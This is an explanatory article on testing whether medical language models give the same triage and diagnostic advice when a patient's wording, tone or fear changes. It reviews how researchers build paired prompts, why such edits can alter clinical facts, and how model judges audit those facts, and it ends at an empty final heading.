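# Testing medical language models for robustness to patients' wording, tone and emotion

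## Why a patient's way of speaking is tested

Robustness testing of medical language models checks whether a model gives the same medical advice when patients describe the same illness in different ways. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to respond to the text it receives. Medical language models include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, when people ask them health questions, and models trained further on medical writing. To test a model, evaluators write two versions of the same case, send both to the model and compare the answers.

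A 54-year-old with a tight chest might describe it in a flat tone: "I'm 54. For two days my chest has felt tight when I climb the stairs. It goes away after about five minutes if I sit down. I take a tablet for blood pressure. My father had a heart attack at 58." The same person might instead sound frightened: "Please help, I'm so scared. I'm 54 and for two days my chest has felt tight when I climb the stairs. It goes away after about five minutes if I sit down, but I can't stop thinking about it. I take a tablet for blood pressure, and my father had a heart attack at 58. I'm terrified."

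The two messages are medically equivalent. Both describe new chest tightness on exertion in someone with risk factors for heart disease, so triage (deciding how urgently a patient should be seen, and by whom) should give the same result. Here a doctor should see the person the same day. The differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings, should also be the same. Angina, which is pain from a heart muscle short of blood, belongs near the top, with acid reflux, a strained muscle and anxiety further down. In both cases the next step is an examination and a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

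A good reply to the second message would probably still differ in manner, acknowledging the fear first and using shorter sentences and plainer words. Some evidence suggests that patients want this kind of adjustment. For *Patients With Worry* (2005), researchers asked 100 primary care patients to imagine having chest pain and to choose from a videotape how they would tell their doctor. Only 17% chose to describe just the symptoms. The others chose to hint at a worry or state it outright, and the style patients chose predicted the kind of response they preferred. The percentages are less trustworthy because the pain was imaginary, but they suggest that complaints expressed without worry may be unusual. A test should not mark a model down for answering a frightened person more gently.

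Evaluators call a short written description of a patient's case, used as a test question, a vignette. A prompt is the text that a model receives, and a prompt pair is two versions of one case that should carry the same clinical facts and differ only in how they are told. The edit that turns the original into the altered version is the perturbation. Some perturbations change the tone, the attitude or feeling a message conveys, such as fear, urgency, doubt or drama. Others change the register, the variety of language that a situation calls for. For example, a clinician's note has "dyspnoea" where a patient writes "out of breath". Hedging, the use of words such as "maybe" or "I think" to mark uncertainty, is common in patients' messages, and evaluators often test it separately.

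### Who sends these messages

Many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. These two uses are forms of diagnosis and triage. The survey also found that 18% use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about, and people seldom write about such things in the tone of a textbook.

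Often no health professional sees a patient's exchange with a chatbot. In a poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the rest may have had no advice other than the chatbot's.

Clinics use the same technology to communicate with patients. Patients in the United States write to their doctors through online portals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds* reports 1.34 billion messages between January 2020 and December 2025 in the records of one software company, Epic. Hospitals have looked for help with this load. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimate that 42% use AI to generate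 portal messages and 32% have a chatbot for patients.

A drafted reply carries less risk than a chatbot's direct answer because a clinician reads it before the patient does. Clinicians also seem to use drafts selectively. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. In the live pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians nearly always edited a draft before sending it. Most of this evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4. Even when clinicians check drafts, they start from the model's reading of the patient's message and have to notice if fear or hedging has distorted that reading.

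### Exam questions and patients' messages

Developers have mostly measured models' medical ability with exam questions. An exam question on the case above would read roughly: "A 54-year-old with treated hypertension and a family history of coronary disease presents with two days of exertional chest tightness relieved by rest." The writer of that question has already done much of the diagnostic work by selecting the facts that matter, putting them in the customary order, and changing "when I climb the stairs" to "exertional", a word that points a trained reader towards the heart. A patient does none of this, and may not mention the decisive fact until the fourth sentence, after apologizing for being a bother.

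In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, cover a narrower range of language than real care does because so many come from licensing exams. They cite a study in which the accuracy of GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, fell from 71% on the exam set MedQA to 28% on cases from real health records. The drop can't be attributed to wording alone, because the record cases also differ from exam questions in content, but it does show that an exam score is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. In MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Gourabathina says that the medical data behind these models are usually "cleaned and structured", unlike patients' writing.

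A prompt pair keeps the illness the same and changes only how the patient describes it, which separates the effect of tone from other differences between patients. Scoring models on real patients' messages would also be useful, but it wouldn't isolate tone in this way. Frightened patients may on average be sicker or younger than calm ones, or have different illnesses, and any of these differences could explain why a model did worse on their messages.

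### Answers that should hold and answers that should move

Invariance means that an answer does not change when only an irrelevant feature of the input changes. Let *f(x)* be the model's answer to a message *x*, for instance its triage level, and let *s* be an edit to the message's style. An invariance test checks whether *f(s(x)) = f(x)*. In the chest-tightness case, *x* is the flat message, *s(x)* is the frightened one, and the model should answer "see a doctor today" to both.

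Requiring a model to give the same advice whatever the patient's tone is a weak test on its own, because a program that sent every patient to the emergency department would pass. This is a practical danger. The four models that Gourabathina and her co-authors tested (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med) recommended care at home at an average rate close to zero, and consistency across tones means little when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer.

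A test of invariance therefore needs a complement. Let *c* be an edit that changes a decisive clinical fact. Then *f(c(x))* should differ from *f(x)* in a direction that the tester has fixed beforehand. If the patient says "it has not gone away for an hour, even sitting down" instead of "it goes away after about five minutes if I sit down", the right advice becomes to call an ambulance. Some recent experiments apply both kinds of edit to the same case. A model that passes both tests has at least responded to the medical content and disregarded the patient's way of speaking. It may still be wrong, since it can make the same mistake however the patient speaks.

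Software engineers developed this way of testing long before anyone tried it on chatbots. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) start from the problem that testers often don't know the correct output. Their example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. On a large network nobody knows the shortest route, so nobody can say whether the output is right. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from one point to another must equal the shortest distance back. In their worked case, a faulty program returns a distance of 34, which would look reasonable on a large network. The tester can reveal the fault by running the program on the same trip backwards and on two legs of it separately, because this requires knowing only how the outputs must relate to each other, not the true distance.

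Medical questions also often lack an agreed correct answer. The medical students who labelled cases for Gourabathina and colleagues only partly agreed on whether a given patient could stay at home. With a prompt pair, evaluators can find a fault without first settling such disagreements. If a model advises a visit for the calm patient and home care for the frightened one, at least one answer is wrong.

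*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language technology with a method called CheckList. It gave the invariance test its present name in this field and called its complement a directional expectation test. The programs it tested included commercial ones that rate whether text is positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not change the rating, but Google's program failed 20.8% of such tests. Adding a phrase like "You are lame" should never make the rating more positive, but the same program failed 34.6% of those tests. These 2019 programs are obsolete, but the results still show that high benchmark scores can hide faults. Models for tasks of this kind already matched human accuracy on the usual benchmarks, and the faults had gone unnoticed. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same logic to language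 models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

Fear in a patient's message is harder to call irrelevant than a place name in a tweet, because fear is sometimes a symptom. A sudden sense of doom can accompany a heart attack, and dread that comes in waves may point to panic disorder. A tester who treats a tone as irrelevant is therefore making a medical judgement about that case, and a poor judgement makes the test invalid. The judgement seems reasonable for the chest-tightness messages, because the frightened writer is afraid of what the tightness might mean, as most people would be, and that fear is no reason to make the examination less urgent.

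### The same symptoms, a different manner

Medical researchers developed the paired case independently and used it to study doctors. *Evaluating Chest Pain* (Birdwell, 1993) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 44 internists to three groups. Two groups watched a videotape of the same actress performing the same scripted interview about chest pain, in a businesslike style for one group and a theatrical style for the other. The interviewer's words appeared only as text on the screen. The third group read a transcript.

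Half of the physicians who saw the businesslike patient suspected a cardiac cause, compared with 13% of those who saw the histrionic patient. The two groups estimated the likelihood of coronary artery disease at 20% and 10%, respectively. After everyone received the same laboratory results, the difference between the estimates shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Even so, 93% of the physicians who saw the businesslike patient still wanted to investigate the heart further, compared with 53% of those who saw the histrionic patient.

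Each group had only about fifteen physicians, so the gap in that last figure comes to some six people, and one actress with one script cannot represent all dramatic patients. Still, the two groups acted differently although their final estimates of the risk were about the same. Asking only for a probability would have suggested that the patient's manner no longer mattered. This is a strong reason for tests of language models to record the recommended next step as well as the diagnosis.

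Later experiments used written vignettes about patients whom doctors find difficult. In *Do patients' disruptive behaviours influence the accuracy of a doctor's diagnosis?*, Schmidt, Van Gog and colleagues (2017) gave 63 family practice residents three simple and three complex cases, in which the patient behaved either neutrally or in a distressing way. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean diagnostic accuracy was 0.64 for neutral patients and 0.54 for difficult ones. The residents spent about as long on both, so haste does not explain the lower accuracy. When they deliberately reviewed the cases, their accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.68 overall, with gains for both kinds of patient.

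A companion experiment looked for the mechanism. In *Why patients' disruptive behaviours impair diagnostic reasoning* (2017), 74 internal medicine residents diagnosed eight vignettes that were exactly the same except for the patient's behaviour. Each resident saw half of the cases in the difficult version and half in the neutral one, and the researchers balanced which cases came in which version. This is already the design of a prompt pair in all but name. Accuracy was 0.51 for neutral patients and 0.41 for difficult ones. Afterwards the residents tried to recall what they had read:

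| What the residents recalled | Neutral patient | Difficult patient |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical findings | 32.5% | 29.8% |
| Patient's behaviours | 17.9% | 25.5% |

The researchers attribute this to the behaviour taking up mental resources that the residents needed to process the clinical findings. This is plausible, though recall of the findings fell by less than three percentage points, which looks small beside a drop in accuracy of a tenth of the scale. The residents may also have disliked these patients. The patients' behaviour was also much more extreme than that of a frightened or hesitant patient. According to Relias Media's *Why Difficult Patients Make Correct Diagnosis Less Likely*, one of the patients threatened the doctor and another accused the doctor of discrimination.

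*How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a narrative review, describes some small video studies that come closer to ordinary distress. In one of them, 25 physicians thought aloud about filmed consultations to which the researchers had added complications such as emotional volatility, limited English or a patient who suggested the wrong diagnosis. The physicians often dismissed the emotional volatility as unimportant. They were more likely to miss key data when a consultation contained two complications at once.

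None of these results predicts how a language model will behave. Divided attention and dislike were proposed to explain how people behave, and a model that showed the same pattern might well do so for other reasons, such as having learned from text in which doctors answer dramatic patients differently. The materials can still be used to test models, and researchers have already reused some of them. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* compares ChatGPT with residents on vignettes from five earlier experiments on bias in diagnosis.

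The actress in 1993 could change her voice and face without changing a word of the script. Someone typing to a chatbot has only words, so an evaluator who wants a frightened version must rewrite the message, and a rewrite can easily alter a fact. If the frightened message about the tight chest had used "every time I climb the stairs" instead of the flat version's "when I climb the stairs", the two patients would have differed in how often the symptom came on as well as in how scared they were.

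## How the paired prompts are built

To build a prompt pair, evaluators choose a case and check that the feature they plan to change is clinically irrelevant to it. They then edit the text, fix any inconsistencies the edit creates, and ask the same question about both versions. A careless choice at any step makes the versions differ in more than tone.

### Where the cases come from

Many evaluators start from MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, kept questions that describe a patient, ask about diagnosis, treatment or investigation, and contain some of the patient's own account, which they recognised by phrases such as "she states". They drew 1,000 of the 2,921 questions that remained. Exam cases contain all the necessary facts and have a known answer, but they are written in a clinician's prose,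 so the evaluator has to invent the patient's voice.

Posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer health questions, are by contrast real and often emotional before anyone edits them. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) quote one in *The Medium is the Message*, in which a 21-year-old woman describes a seizure and then a migraine. She writes that her family has always treated her as if she were faking illness, and adds "please help". The original in a pair like this is already emotional, so an edit that adds emotional words can only make it more so.

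OncQA contains 100 synthetic cancer cases generated with GPT-4. Each case has a short medical record followed by a patient message. In one, the patient writes "I've developed a rash on my arms and legs over the past few days" and asks whether the treatment is to blame. Evaluators edit only the message, so the diagnosis and drug list stay fixed. However, GPT-4, not patients, wrote the original messages, and they are much tidier than the Reddit posts.

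A fourth source is HealthCareMagic, a website where patients consult doctors in writing. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, searched the first 20,000 of its 100,000 published exchanges and kept 2,697 messages in which the patient explicitly asks for a diagnosis or cause. They excluded messages in which the patient asks only whether something is serious or what to do about it. Those are triage questions, so the collection is better suited to testing diagnosis than triage.

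The Reddit and HealthCareMagic writers expected a human to answer. None of the four sources contains messages that patients wrote to a chatbot.

### Removing cases that the edit would spoil

*The Medium is the Message*, a paper from MIT, also tested edits that change a patient's gender, so it excluded cases in which gender matters, such as ovarian or prostate cancer. This cut OncQA from 100 cases to 61 and the paper's r/AskDocs set from 175 to 147. For a later benchmark, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened the cases with a long list of search terms. The list includes "pregnant" and "prostate" but also "ultrasound", "thyroid" and "period", so it probably discards some cases where gender is irrelevant, though the only harm is that fewer cases remain.

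Tone edits need a filter separate from the gender filter, to catch every case in which emotion helps to make the diagnosis. For example, the woman with the seizure reported "immediate, intense anxiety" when she came round. Fear can be part of a seizure or its aftermath, so a doctor could reasonably read extra fear in her message as a symptom.

The MIT researchers sensibly make no tone edits to vignettes that clinicians wrote, because a patient's style cannot show in someone else's prose.

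### Five kinds of edit

The flat message about chest tightness from the previous section is a convenient example for comparing edits. With "What should I do?" added at the end, it has 45 words.

The smallest edit adds a sentence and leaves the case itself unchanged. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, placed an emotional sentence before each exam question. In one experiment they used a template with three strengths, such as "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Placing "I am very afraid" before the chest message adds four words and changes none of the original 45, so no clinical fact is lost.

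This edit doesn't make clear whose fear it is. An exam question describes the patient in the third person, so the "I" who is afraid could be a relative, a student or a doctor. For their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for sentences expressing the speaker's attitude towards the assistant solving the problem, which is quite different from fear of an illness. Li and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by adding a sentence after the case that attributes the emotion to the patient: "The patient has expressed being extremely worried about their condition". But in their printed example the question also changes, from "What is the most likely diagnosis?" to "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?", although no options follow. A model that answered differently might be reacting to the missing options.

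A rule-based edit makes the same mechanical change to every message. *The Medium is the Message* uses five such edits: replacing full stops with exclamation marks, putting the text in all capitals, putting it in all lower case, adding random typos and adding random extra spaces. In the chest message, the first rule replaces five full stops and leaves the words unchanged. Capitals change how every word looks but not how it is spelled. The typo rule inserts or replaces letters at 3% of positions, or about six places in this message.

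Anyone can repeat such edits exactly, and there is no risk of a language model adding details. However, the rules ignore meaning, so changing one letter can turn "my chest has felt tight" into "my chest has felt right". The typos also look odd. A printed example contains "pastV feWw days", with capitals where a hurried typist would rarely put them. The researchers use typos and stray spaces to represent patients with limited English or little skill with technology, but people writing in a second language are more likely to make mistakes in grammar or word choice than to insert random letters.

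For the third kind of edit, evaluators use a language model to add hedges or expressive words. A hedged chest message might begin, "I'm 54. For maybe two days my chest has felt kind of tight when I climb the stairs. I think it goes away after about five minutes if I sit down." This adds five words and removes none. The result sounds more like a person than the mechanical edits do, but the model places the words, and their position can affect the medical history. "Maybe two days" makes the start of the illness less certain, while a "maybe" in the closing question would leave the history unchanged. Expressive words can also alter the history, since "really tight" arguably describes a worse symptom than "tight". In the expressive version of the OncQA rash message, the patient asks "Is this really a side effect of my treatment", which turns a plain question into something close to disbelief.

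A full retelling goes much further. Singh and colleagues used a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to retell each exam case in three voices. One is clinical, one is full of worries about money and work, and one draws on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. In the second of these voices the chest message could become:

> I clean offices for a living, and if I miss a shift I don't get paid, so I've been putting this off. The last two days, going up the stairs, it's like somebody's pulled a belt tight round my chest. I have to sit on the step, and after five minutes or so it lets go. I'm 54. I'm on a tablet for my blood pressure, and my dad had his heart attack at 58. So what am I supposed to do?

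This version has 82 words, of which 24 survive in order from the original 45 and 58 are new. Of the five edits, it gives the fullest impression of a person, but it changes length, order, vocabulary and background together and holds almost nothing constant except the illness. The comparison to a belt may itself be a diagnostic clue, because doctors associate a tight band around the chest with the heart. Length is also hard to control. Singh and colleagues asked for 10 to 25% more words in the two patient voices, but the exam cases averaged 137 words and the retellings 261 and 301.

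Changing too little of a case's wording can leave the patient talking like a doctor. Li and colleagues also tried changing only the grammatical person of exam cases, and in their example a man with leukaemia reports, "My spleen feels markedly enlarged on examination."

The last kind of edit runs in reverse, from a real message to neutral prose. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite each HealthCareMagic message as a short third-person summary without the emotion, the small talk or the details of the patient's life that have no medical use. Every summary ends with the same question about the most likely diagnosis. The frightened chest message in the previous section has 57 words, and its neutral counterpart might read:

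> A 54-year-old patient reports two days of chest tightness on climbing stairs, which resolves after about five minutes of sitting. The patient takes medication for blood pressure. The patient's father had a heart attack at 58. What is the most likely diagnosis?

Eighteen of the 57 words remain in order, and 24 are new. The design's great strength is that a patient wrote the emotional message in the pair, so nobody had to imagine how a frightened patient writes. Its weakness is that the rewriting removes so much at once. The original message mixed a plea for reassurance with a question about treatment, while the rewritten one makes a single request, for a diagnosis, and a model was used to choose which personal details to drop as irrelevant. Li and colleagues partly address this by also removing content, format and tone separately.

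### Cleaning the text and fixing the question

A language model asked to edit a message often introduces the result with a line such as "Here is the message with more uncertain language." If left in, that line reveals to the model under test that the message was altered. The MIT researchers therefore removed such references to the instructions from the edited text.

All three MIT studies asked yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in to be seen, and whether to allocate a resource such as a test or referral. In *The Medium is the Message*, the models replied freely, and a second model extracted the three answers from each reply. *The MedPerturb Dataset* asked for "yes" or "no" directly, and *Sense and Sensitivity* put all three questions into a single prompt in which only the case text varied. Restricting the models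 to "yes" or "no" makes their answers easier to compare, but a patient using a chatbot would never receive a reply of just three words.

The patient's question can change between paired prompts even when the evaluator's question stays the same. The instructions for *Sense and Sensitivity* tell the editing model to keep the patient's core question intact, but in their worked example of an uncertain edit, only the question changes. "Should I be worried?!" becomes "I'm not sure if I should be worried?", while the symptom, arms that hurt after a sneeze, stays unhedged. Full retellings change the question's wording even more. Only 30% of Singh and colleagues' retellings in the voice of money worries, and 58% of those in the cultural voice, repeat the exam's question word for word.

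### How a stereotype enters through the instructions

The MIT studies call their two tone edits "colorful" and "uncertain". The instructions to the editing model became milder over time:

| Study | "Colorful" edit | "Uncertain" edit |
|---|---|---|
| *The Medium is the Message* | Exclamations ("good heavens, hey, oh"), expletives ("wow, woah"), adverbs ("really, very, quite, special") | Hedges ("well, kind of, sort of, possibly, maybe"), verbs ("think, suppose, seem, imagine") |
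| *The MedPerturb Dataset* | Same types of word, without "good heavens" and "special" | Same words |
| *Sense and Sensitivity* | "Really, very, quite", at most two a sentence, no capitals or "URGENT" | "I think, maybe, possibly, a bit, a little", at most two a sentence |

In *The Medium is the Message*, the colourful edit represents patients with "a more dramatic disposition" and the uncertain edit represents patients with health anxiety. The word lists came from research on computer programs that guess an author's gender, not from the writing of dramatic or anxious patients. The researchers note that both people and programs have associated such language with women. They built the test partly to detect bias, but using words linked to female authors to represent dramatic or anxious patients introduces a stereotype into it.

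Hedging is an unreliable sign of health anxiety. Someone with health anxiety may hedge, but may also write that the lump is definitely cancer. People also hedge out of politeness, or because they don't remember when the pain began. "Good heavens" is a poor marker of distress too, because it sounds dated and theatrical, and a distressed patient on a phone would probably not write it.

The researchers' own measurements give a further reason to doubt the colourful edits. They scored every version with an automatic sentiment tool, where lower numbers mean more negative text. The average rose slightly, from −0.741 for the OncQA originals to −0.630 for the colourful versions, and from −0.279 to −0.240 for the Reddit posts. Words like "wow" and "special" may well be the reason. Sentiment scores are crude, but an edit meant to convey distress should not raise them.

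The later instructions avoid the worst of this. Still, *Sense and Sensitivity* tells its editing model that it is an expert in adding "dramatic/colorful" or "uncertain/anxious" language, which again treats colourful language as dramatic and uncertain language as anxious. Its example of a colourful edit, "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?", only adds the word "really", and does so a little unnaturally. If a model changes its advice after such an edit, it is sensitive to intensifiers, which is worth knowing, but the edit contains too little to show an effect of dramatic patients.

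### Edits written by people

One way to avoid artificial wording is to have people write the edits. Zhao and colleagues had four graduate students write a sentence for each of six emotions for 250 MedQA questions, without help from AI. The researchers then tested one model, Qwen3-14B, with both the students' sentences and GPT-4o's, and found the same overall pattern.

This is mildly reassuring about the single added sentence. It doesn't show that GPT-4o writes like a patient, because the students weren't patients either. They had instructions to make each emotion explicit, so both sets of sentences were written to express a requested emotion. The comparison also leaves out hedges and full retellings, where a model has far more opportunities to make mistakes.

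The available check on retellings is doctors' ratings of their realism. Three physicians scored 300 of the texts by Singh and colleagues on a scale from 1 to 5. The clinical voice averaged 4.89, the voice expressing money worries 4.64 and the cultural voice 4.19. These scores deserve little weight because the physicians agreed poorly, one of them gave every text a 5, and doctors are better judges of clinical notes than of how people talk to their families.

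One printed case suggests that the scores are too high. A shopkeeper with dementia, speaking in the cultural voice, complains that everyday words "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket". Hardly anyone would type that to a chatbot. The line also undermines the case, because trouble finding words is one of the man's main symptoms, yet he describes it in fluent similes. Singh and colleagues had banned stock phrases such as "my family insisted" to avoid caricature, and they rightly present the voices as controlled templates, not as portraits of real communities.

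### How people write to chatbots

Logs of real conversations offer a better standard of realism. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 English-language health conversations, containing 25,000 user messages, from two large public sets of chatbot logs. The average message had 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), less than half the length of the flat chest message. Single exchanges made up 55% of the conversations.

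Users rarely expressed emotion openly. They reacted positively in 1.23% of conversations and negatively in 1.99%, and the negative reactions include mere disagreement with the chatbot. Leading questions were far more common. About 23% of the messages that asked about treatment were questions like "Will this drug work for my condition?", which hints at the answer the user hopes for.

These figures probably understate how much emotion patients express. The average includes brief factual queries, such as what a vasectomy is, which rarely prompt fear. The researchers removed conversations labelled toxic, and people who know that others may read their logs tend to hold back. A model did the labelling, using emotion categories that concern how users manage the conversation, so it may have missed fear expressed within a description of symptoms. But even if the true share of emotional messages is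 several times higher, a message full of "oh" and "wow" would still be unusual.

Real messages differ from test messages most in what they leave out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an experiment in which models assessed medical scenarios accurately when given them directly. When laypeople acted out the same scenarios, performance fell by more than half, largely because people struggled to provide the necessary context. None of the five edits imitates these omissions, because they all aim to keep every clinical fact.

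Lower-case text and a light hedge look most like the messages in the logs. A single frightened sentence is believable but less typical, and the 2025 word lists and the cultural retellings are least like what people seem to write. The reverse edit starts from real messages, but the people who wrote them were addressing a doctor and had reason to explain themselves at length.

A typical chatbot user with the tight chest might send only "chest tight going upstairs, dad had heart attack, should i be worried". This message omits the patient's age, the two days, the relief on sitting down and the blood pressure tablet. Evaluators could still build a fair pair by writing calm and frightened versions with the same gaps, which would test tone on the incomplete messages that chatbots actually receive.

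## Checking that both versions carry the same clinical facts

A prompt pair tests tone only if both versions describe the same illness. If an edit also changes the illness, the model may be right to change its answer, but the evaluator will still record the change as a fault. To find such edits, evaluators use a fact audit, in which people or a model check that the altered version includes every clinical fact from the original.

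### When a change of style changes the case

Fear is the hardest emotion to handle because it can be a symptom as well as a reaction. Mayo Clinic's *Panic attack vs. heart attack* notes that people understandably fear the worst when they have sudden chest pain, but the NHS's *Symptoms* page on heart attacks lists "an overwhelming feeling of anxiety" as a symptom, along with sweating and shortness of breath. The sense of impending doom, which cardiologists call angor animi, can also precede an epileptic seizure or accompany the start of a migraine, according to *Perceptual distortions characteristic of Alice in Wonderland syndrome in contemporary figurative painting*.

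Suppose an editor rewrites the flat chest-tightness message to read "when I climb the stairs my chest goes tight and this overwhelming dread comes over me". The new version keeps the two days, the tablet and the father's heart attack, but it adds a symptom, dread that comes on with the tightness. A careful doctor might call an ambulance instead of offering an appointment that day, and might also move panic attacks up the differential diagnosis. A model that did either would be responding to the added symptom rather than the patient's tone. The frightened message quoted earlier only just avoids this problem, because its closing "I'm terrified" isn't explicitly tied to the tightness.

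Even fear that is clearly a reaction may carry some information. *Distress related to myocardial infarction and cardiovascular outcome* found that patients who remembered more fear of dying during their heart attack also remembered more pain, with a correlation of 0.40. The link is modest, since each accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other, and memory may have distorted both. Still, it isn't unreasonable to guess that a terrified patient is in somewhat more pain.

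Hedges do the most harm when they blur timing. Cleveland Clinic advises people trying to tell a heart attack from a panic attack to consider when the pain started, how long it lasts, how it feels and where it is. Duration also helps to distinguish angina from a heart attack, because angina usually comes on during exercise and passes within a few minutes. The NHS tells people with angina to call 999 if a second dose of their medicine has not worked after five minutes. So in the flat message, "it goes away after about five minutes if I sit down" is the fact that makes an ambulance unnecessary. Changing it to "I think it maybe goes away after a while" removes much of that reassurance. A doctor on the phone would ask a further question, but a chatbot that has to answer at once could reasonably choose the more urgent advice.

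Intensifiers change the clinical facts most when they suggest that a symptom is getting worse. Michigan Medicine's *How to tell the difference between a heart attack and a panic attack* lists chest pain that escalates and peaks after a few minutes as a sign of a heart attack, so "it's getting really, really tight" changes the case far more than "really tight" does.

### Length, sentiment and similarity

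The easiest checks compare summary statistics for the two versions. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues reported the mean length and sentiment score of each set of edited texts to show that their edits were small. For the synthetic cancer cases, the uncertain edit raised the mean length from 115 to 122 and the sentiment score from −0.741 to −0.701. Both changes look negligible, but in the printed example, "I've developed a rash" becomes "I think I've developed a rash", which casts doubt on something the patient can see on her arm.

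The largest shifts in sentiment came from edits that changed no words. Lower case moved the score to −0.941 and capitals moved it to −0.955. Sentiment scoring is not much use for checking clinical content, because it reacts more to capital letters than to doubt about a symptom. Length is a better warning sign, because a version twice as long as the original almost certainly contains something new, but it doesn't show what was added.

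A more recent method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close the two lists are. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tools for testing how far small changes to a prompt lower a model's score. It reports an average similarity of 0.962 (1 means identical) across all its edits except paraphrases. Averages like this can hide serious errors. For example, deleting "not" from a long message barely changes the wording but can reverse a finding.

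### Comparing lists of facts

A model judge, a language model that grades or classifies text, can directly compare the facts in the two versions. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, built such a check for 163 physicians' replies to prostate cancer patients, which language models had edited to sound more empathetic. Doctors wrote these texts, but rewritten patient messages pose the same problem.

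Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, breaks the original *d* into a list of facts *C* and the edited version *d′* into a list *C′*. It then checks each list against the other text:

- Fact recall = the number of facts in *C* that *d′* supports, divided by the number of facts in *C*.
- Fact precision = the number of facts in *C′* that *d* supports, divided by the number of facts in *C′*.

Low recall means that the edit lost facts, and low precision means that it added them. An evaluator needs both measures, because a strong change of tone may add many more facts than it loses, or the reverse. When Luo and colleagues asked for "high" and then "extreme" empathy, recall stayed stable while precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then 0.78. The editing models also added proportionally more to short replies, so added facts may be a particular problem in chatbot messages, which are often only a sentence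 or two long.

The judge also makes mistakes. It flagged 191 of 934 original facts as lost, and two machine learning researchers confirmed 139 of these (73%). They also confirmed 219 of the 262 facts it flagged as added (84%). Many of the false alarms were harmless rewordings. The researchers reviewed only flagged facts, so these percentages do not measure how many real changes the judge missed. Two urologists, working without the judge's output, found problems in 32 of the 163 edited replies, and the judge had flagged a fact of the same kind for about 91% of them. It did worst on false reassurance, an error of tone, catching half of the few cases.

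The instructions for listing facts deliberately exclude emotion. For example, the judge lists only the blood test result from "I'm sorry you're worried. Your PSA is 4.2". This makes sense for a doctor's reply, but it would be a serious mistake for a patient's message. The judge would leave out the "overwhelming dread" in the rewritten chest message, so the comparison would miss the one addition that mattered.

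Evaluators can test a judge before using it by planting errors for it to find. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AegisVox* for a system that removes identifying details from recorded medical conversations. They wrote 45 test cases, some with harmless changes such as paraphrases and others with harmful ones, including flipped negations and changes to certainty, severity, dose or the order of events. GPT-5.4 met the standard they had set. Qwen3-32B caught 35 of the 36 harmful changes and flagged none of the harmless ones.

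On the study's own recordings, however, the two judges gave the same label only about 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was between 0.25 and 0.34. A judge that misses planted errors is unfit for use. But planted errors are probably more obvious than the ones real edits produce, so a judge that finds them may still be unreliable on subtler changes.

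### The rule that the correct answer must stay the same

Romanou and colleagues use a simpler standard, accepting an edit if it does not change the expected correct answer or remove information needed to reach it. This suits their purpose of testing whether scores on general benchmarks fall when questions are edited with changes such as typos, stray spaces and paraphrases. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 edited questions, and it flagged five as failures. An edit can fail by, for example, splitting up "greater than" or deleting an "of" that made a quantity clear. Three people labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

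The 2,400 questions cover only four kinds of edit: typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words. Brittlebench also adds emotional phrases to prompts, but the count of five failures does not include them, so it doesn't show whether changing the tone keeps the clinical facts the same.

The rule is also too lenient when the possible answers are broad. Suppose the question about the chest case is "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and the options are angina, acid reflux, a strained muscle and shingles. Angina is the best choice whether the tightness began two days ago or six months ago. But new angina needs attention much sooner than angina that has been steady for six months, so an edit that changes the timing could pass the rule for a diagnosis question and fail it for a triage question. Evaluators should apply the rule separately to every question they ask.

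Someone must also work out the correct answer to the edited version from scratch, because reusing the original's answer key assumes that the edit did not change the answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues restrict one analysis to cases where physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions, but they acknowledge that matching yes-or-no advice does not prove the versions are equivalent.

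### Auditing 1,000 cases in three voices

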